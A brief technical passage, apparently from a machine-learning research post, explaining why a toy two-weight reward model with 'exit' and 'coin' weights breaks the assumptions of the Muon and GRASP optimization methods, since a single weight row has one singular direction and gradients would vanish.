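The two-weight reward model completely violates the assumptions. As with Muon, a single row of weights has only one singular direction, (a, b), which includes both the exit and the coin. GRASP would reduce every gradient to zero, so weights that start at zero would stay there.
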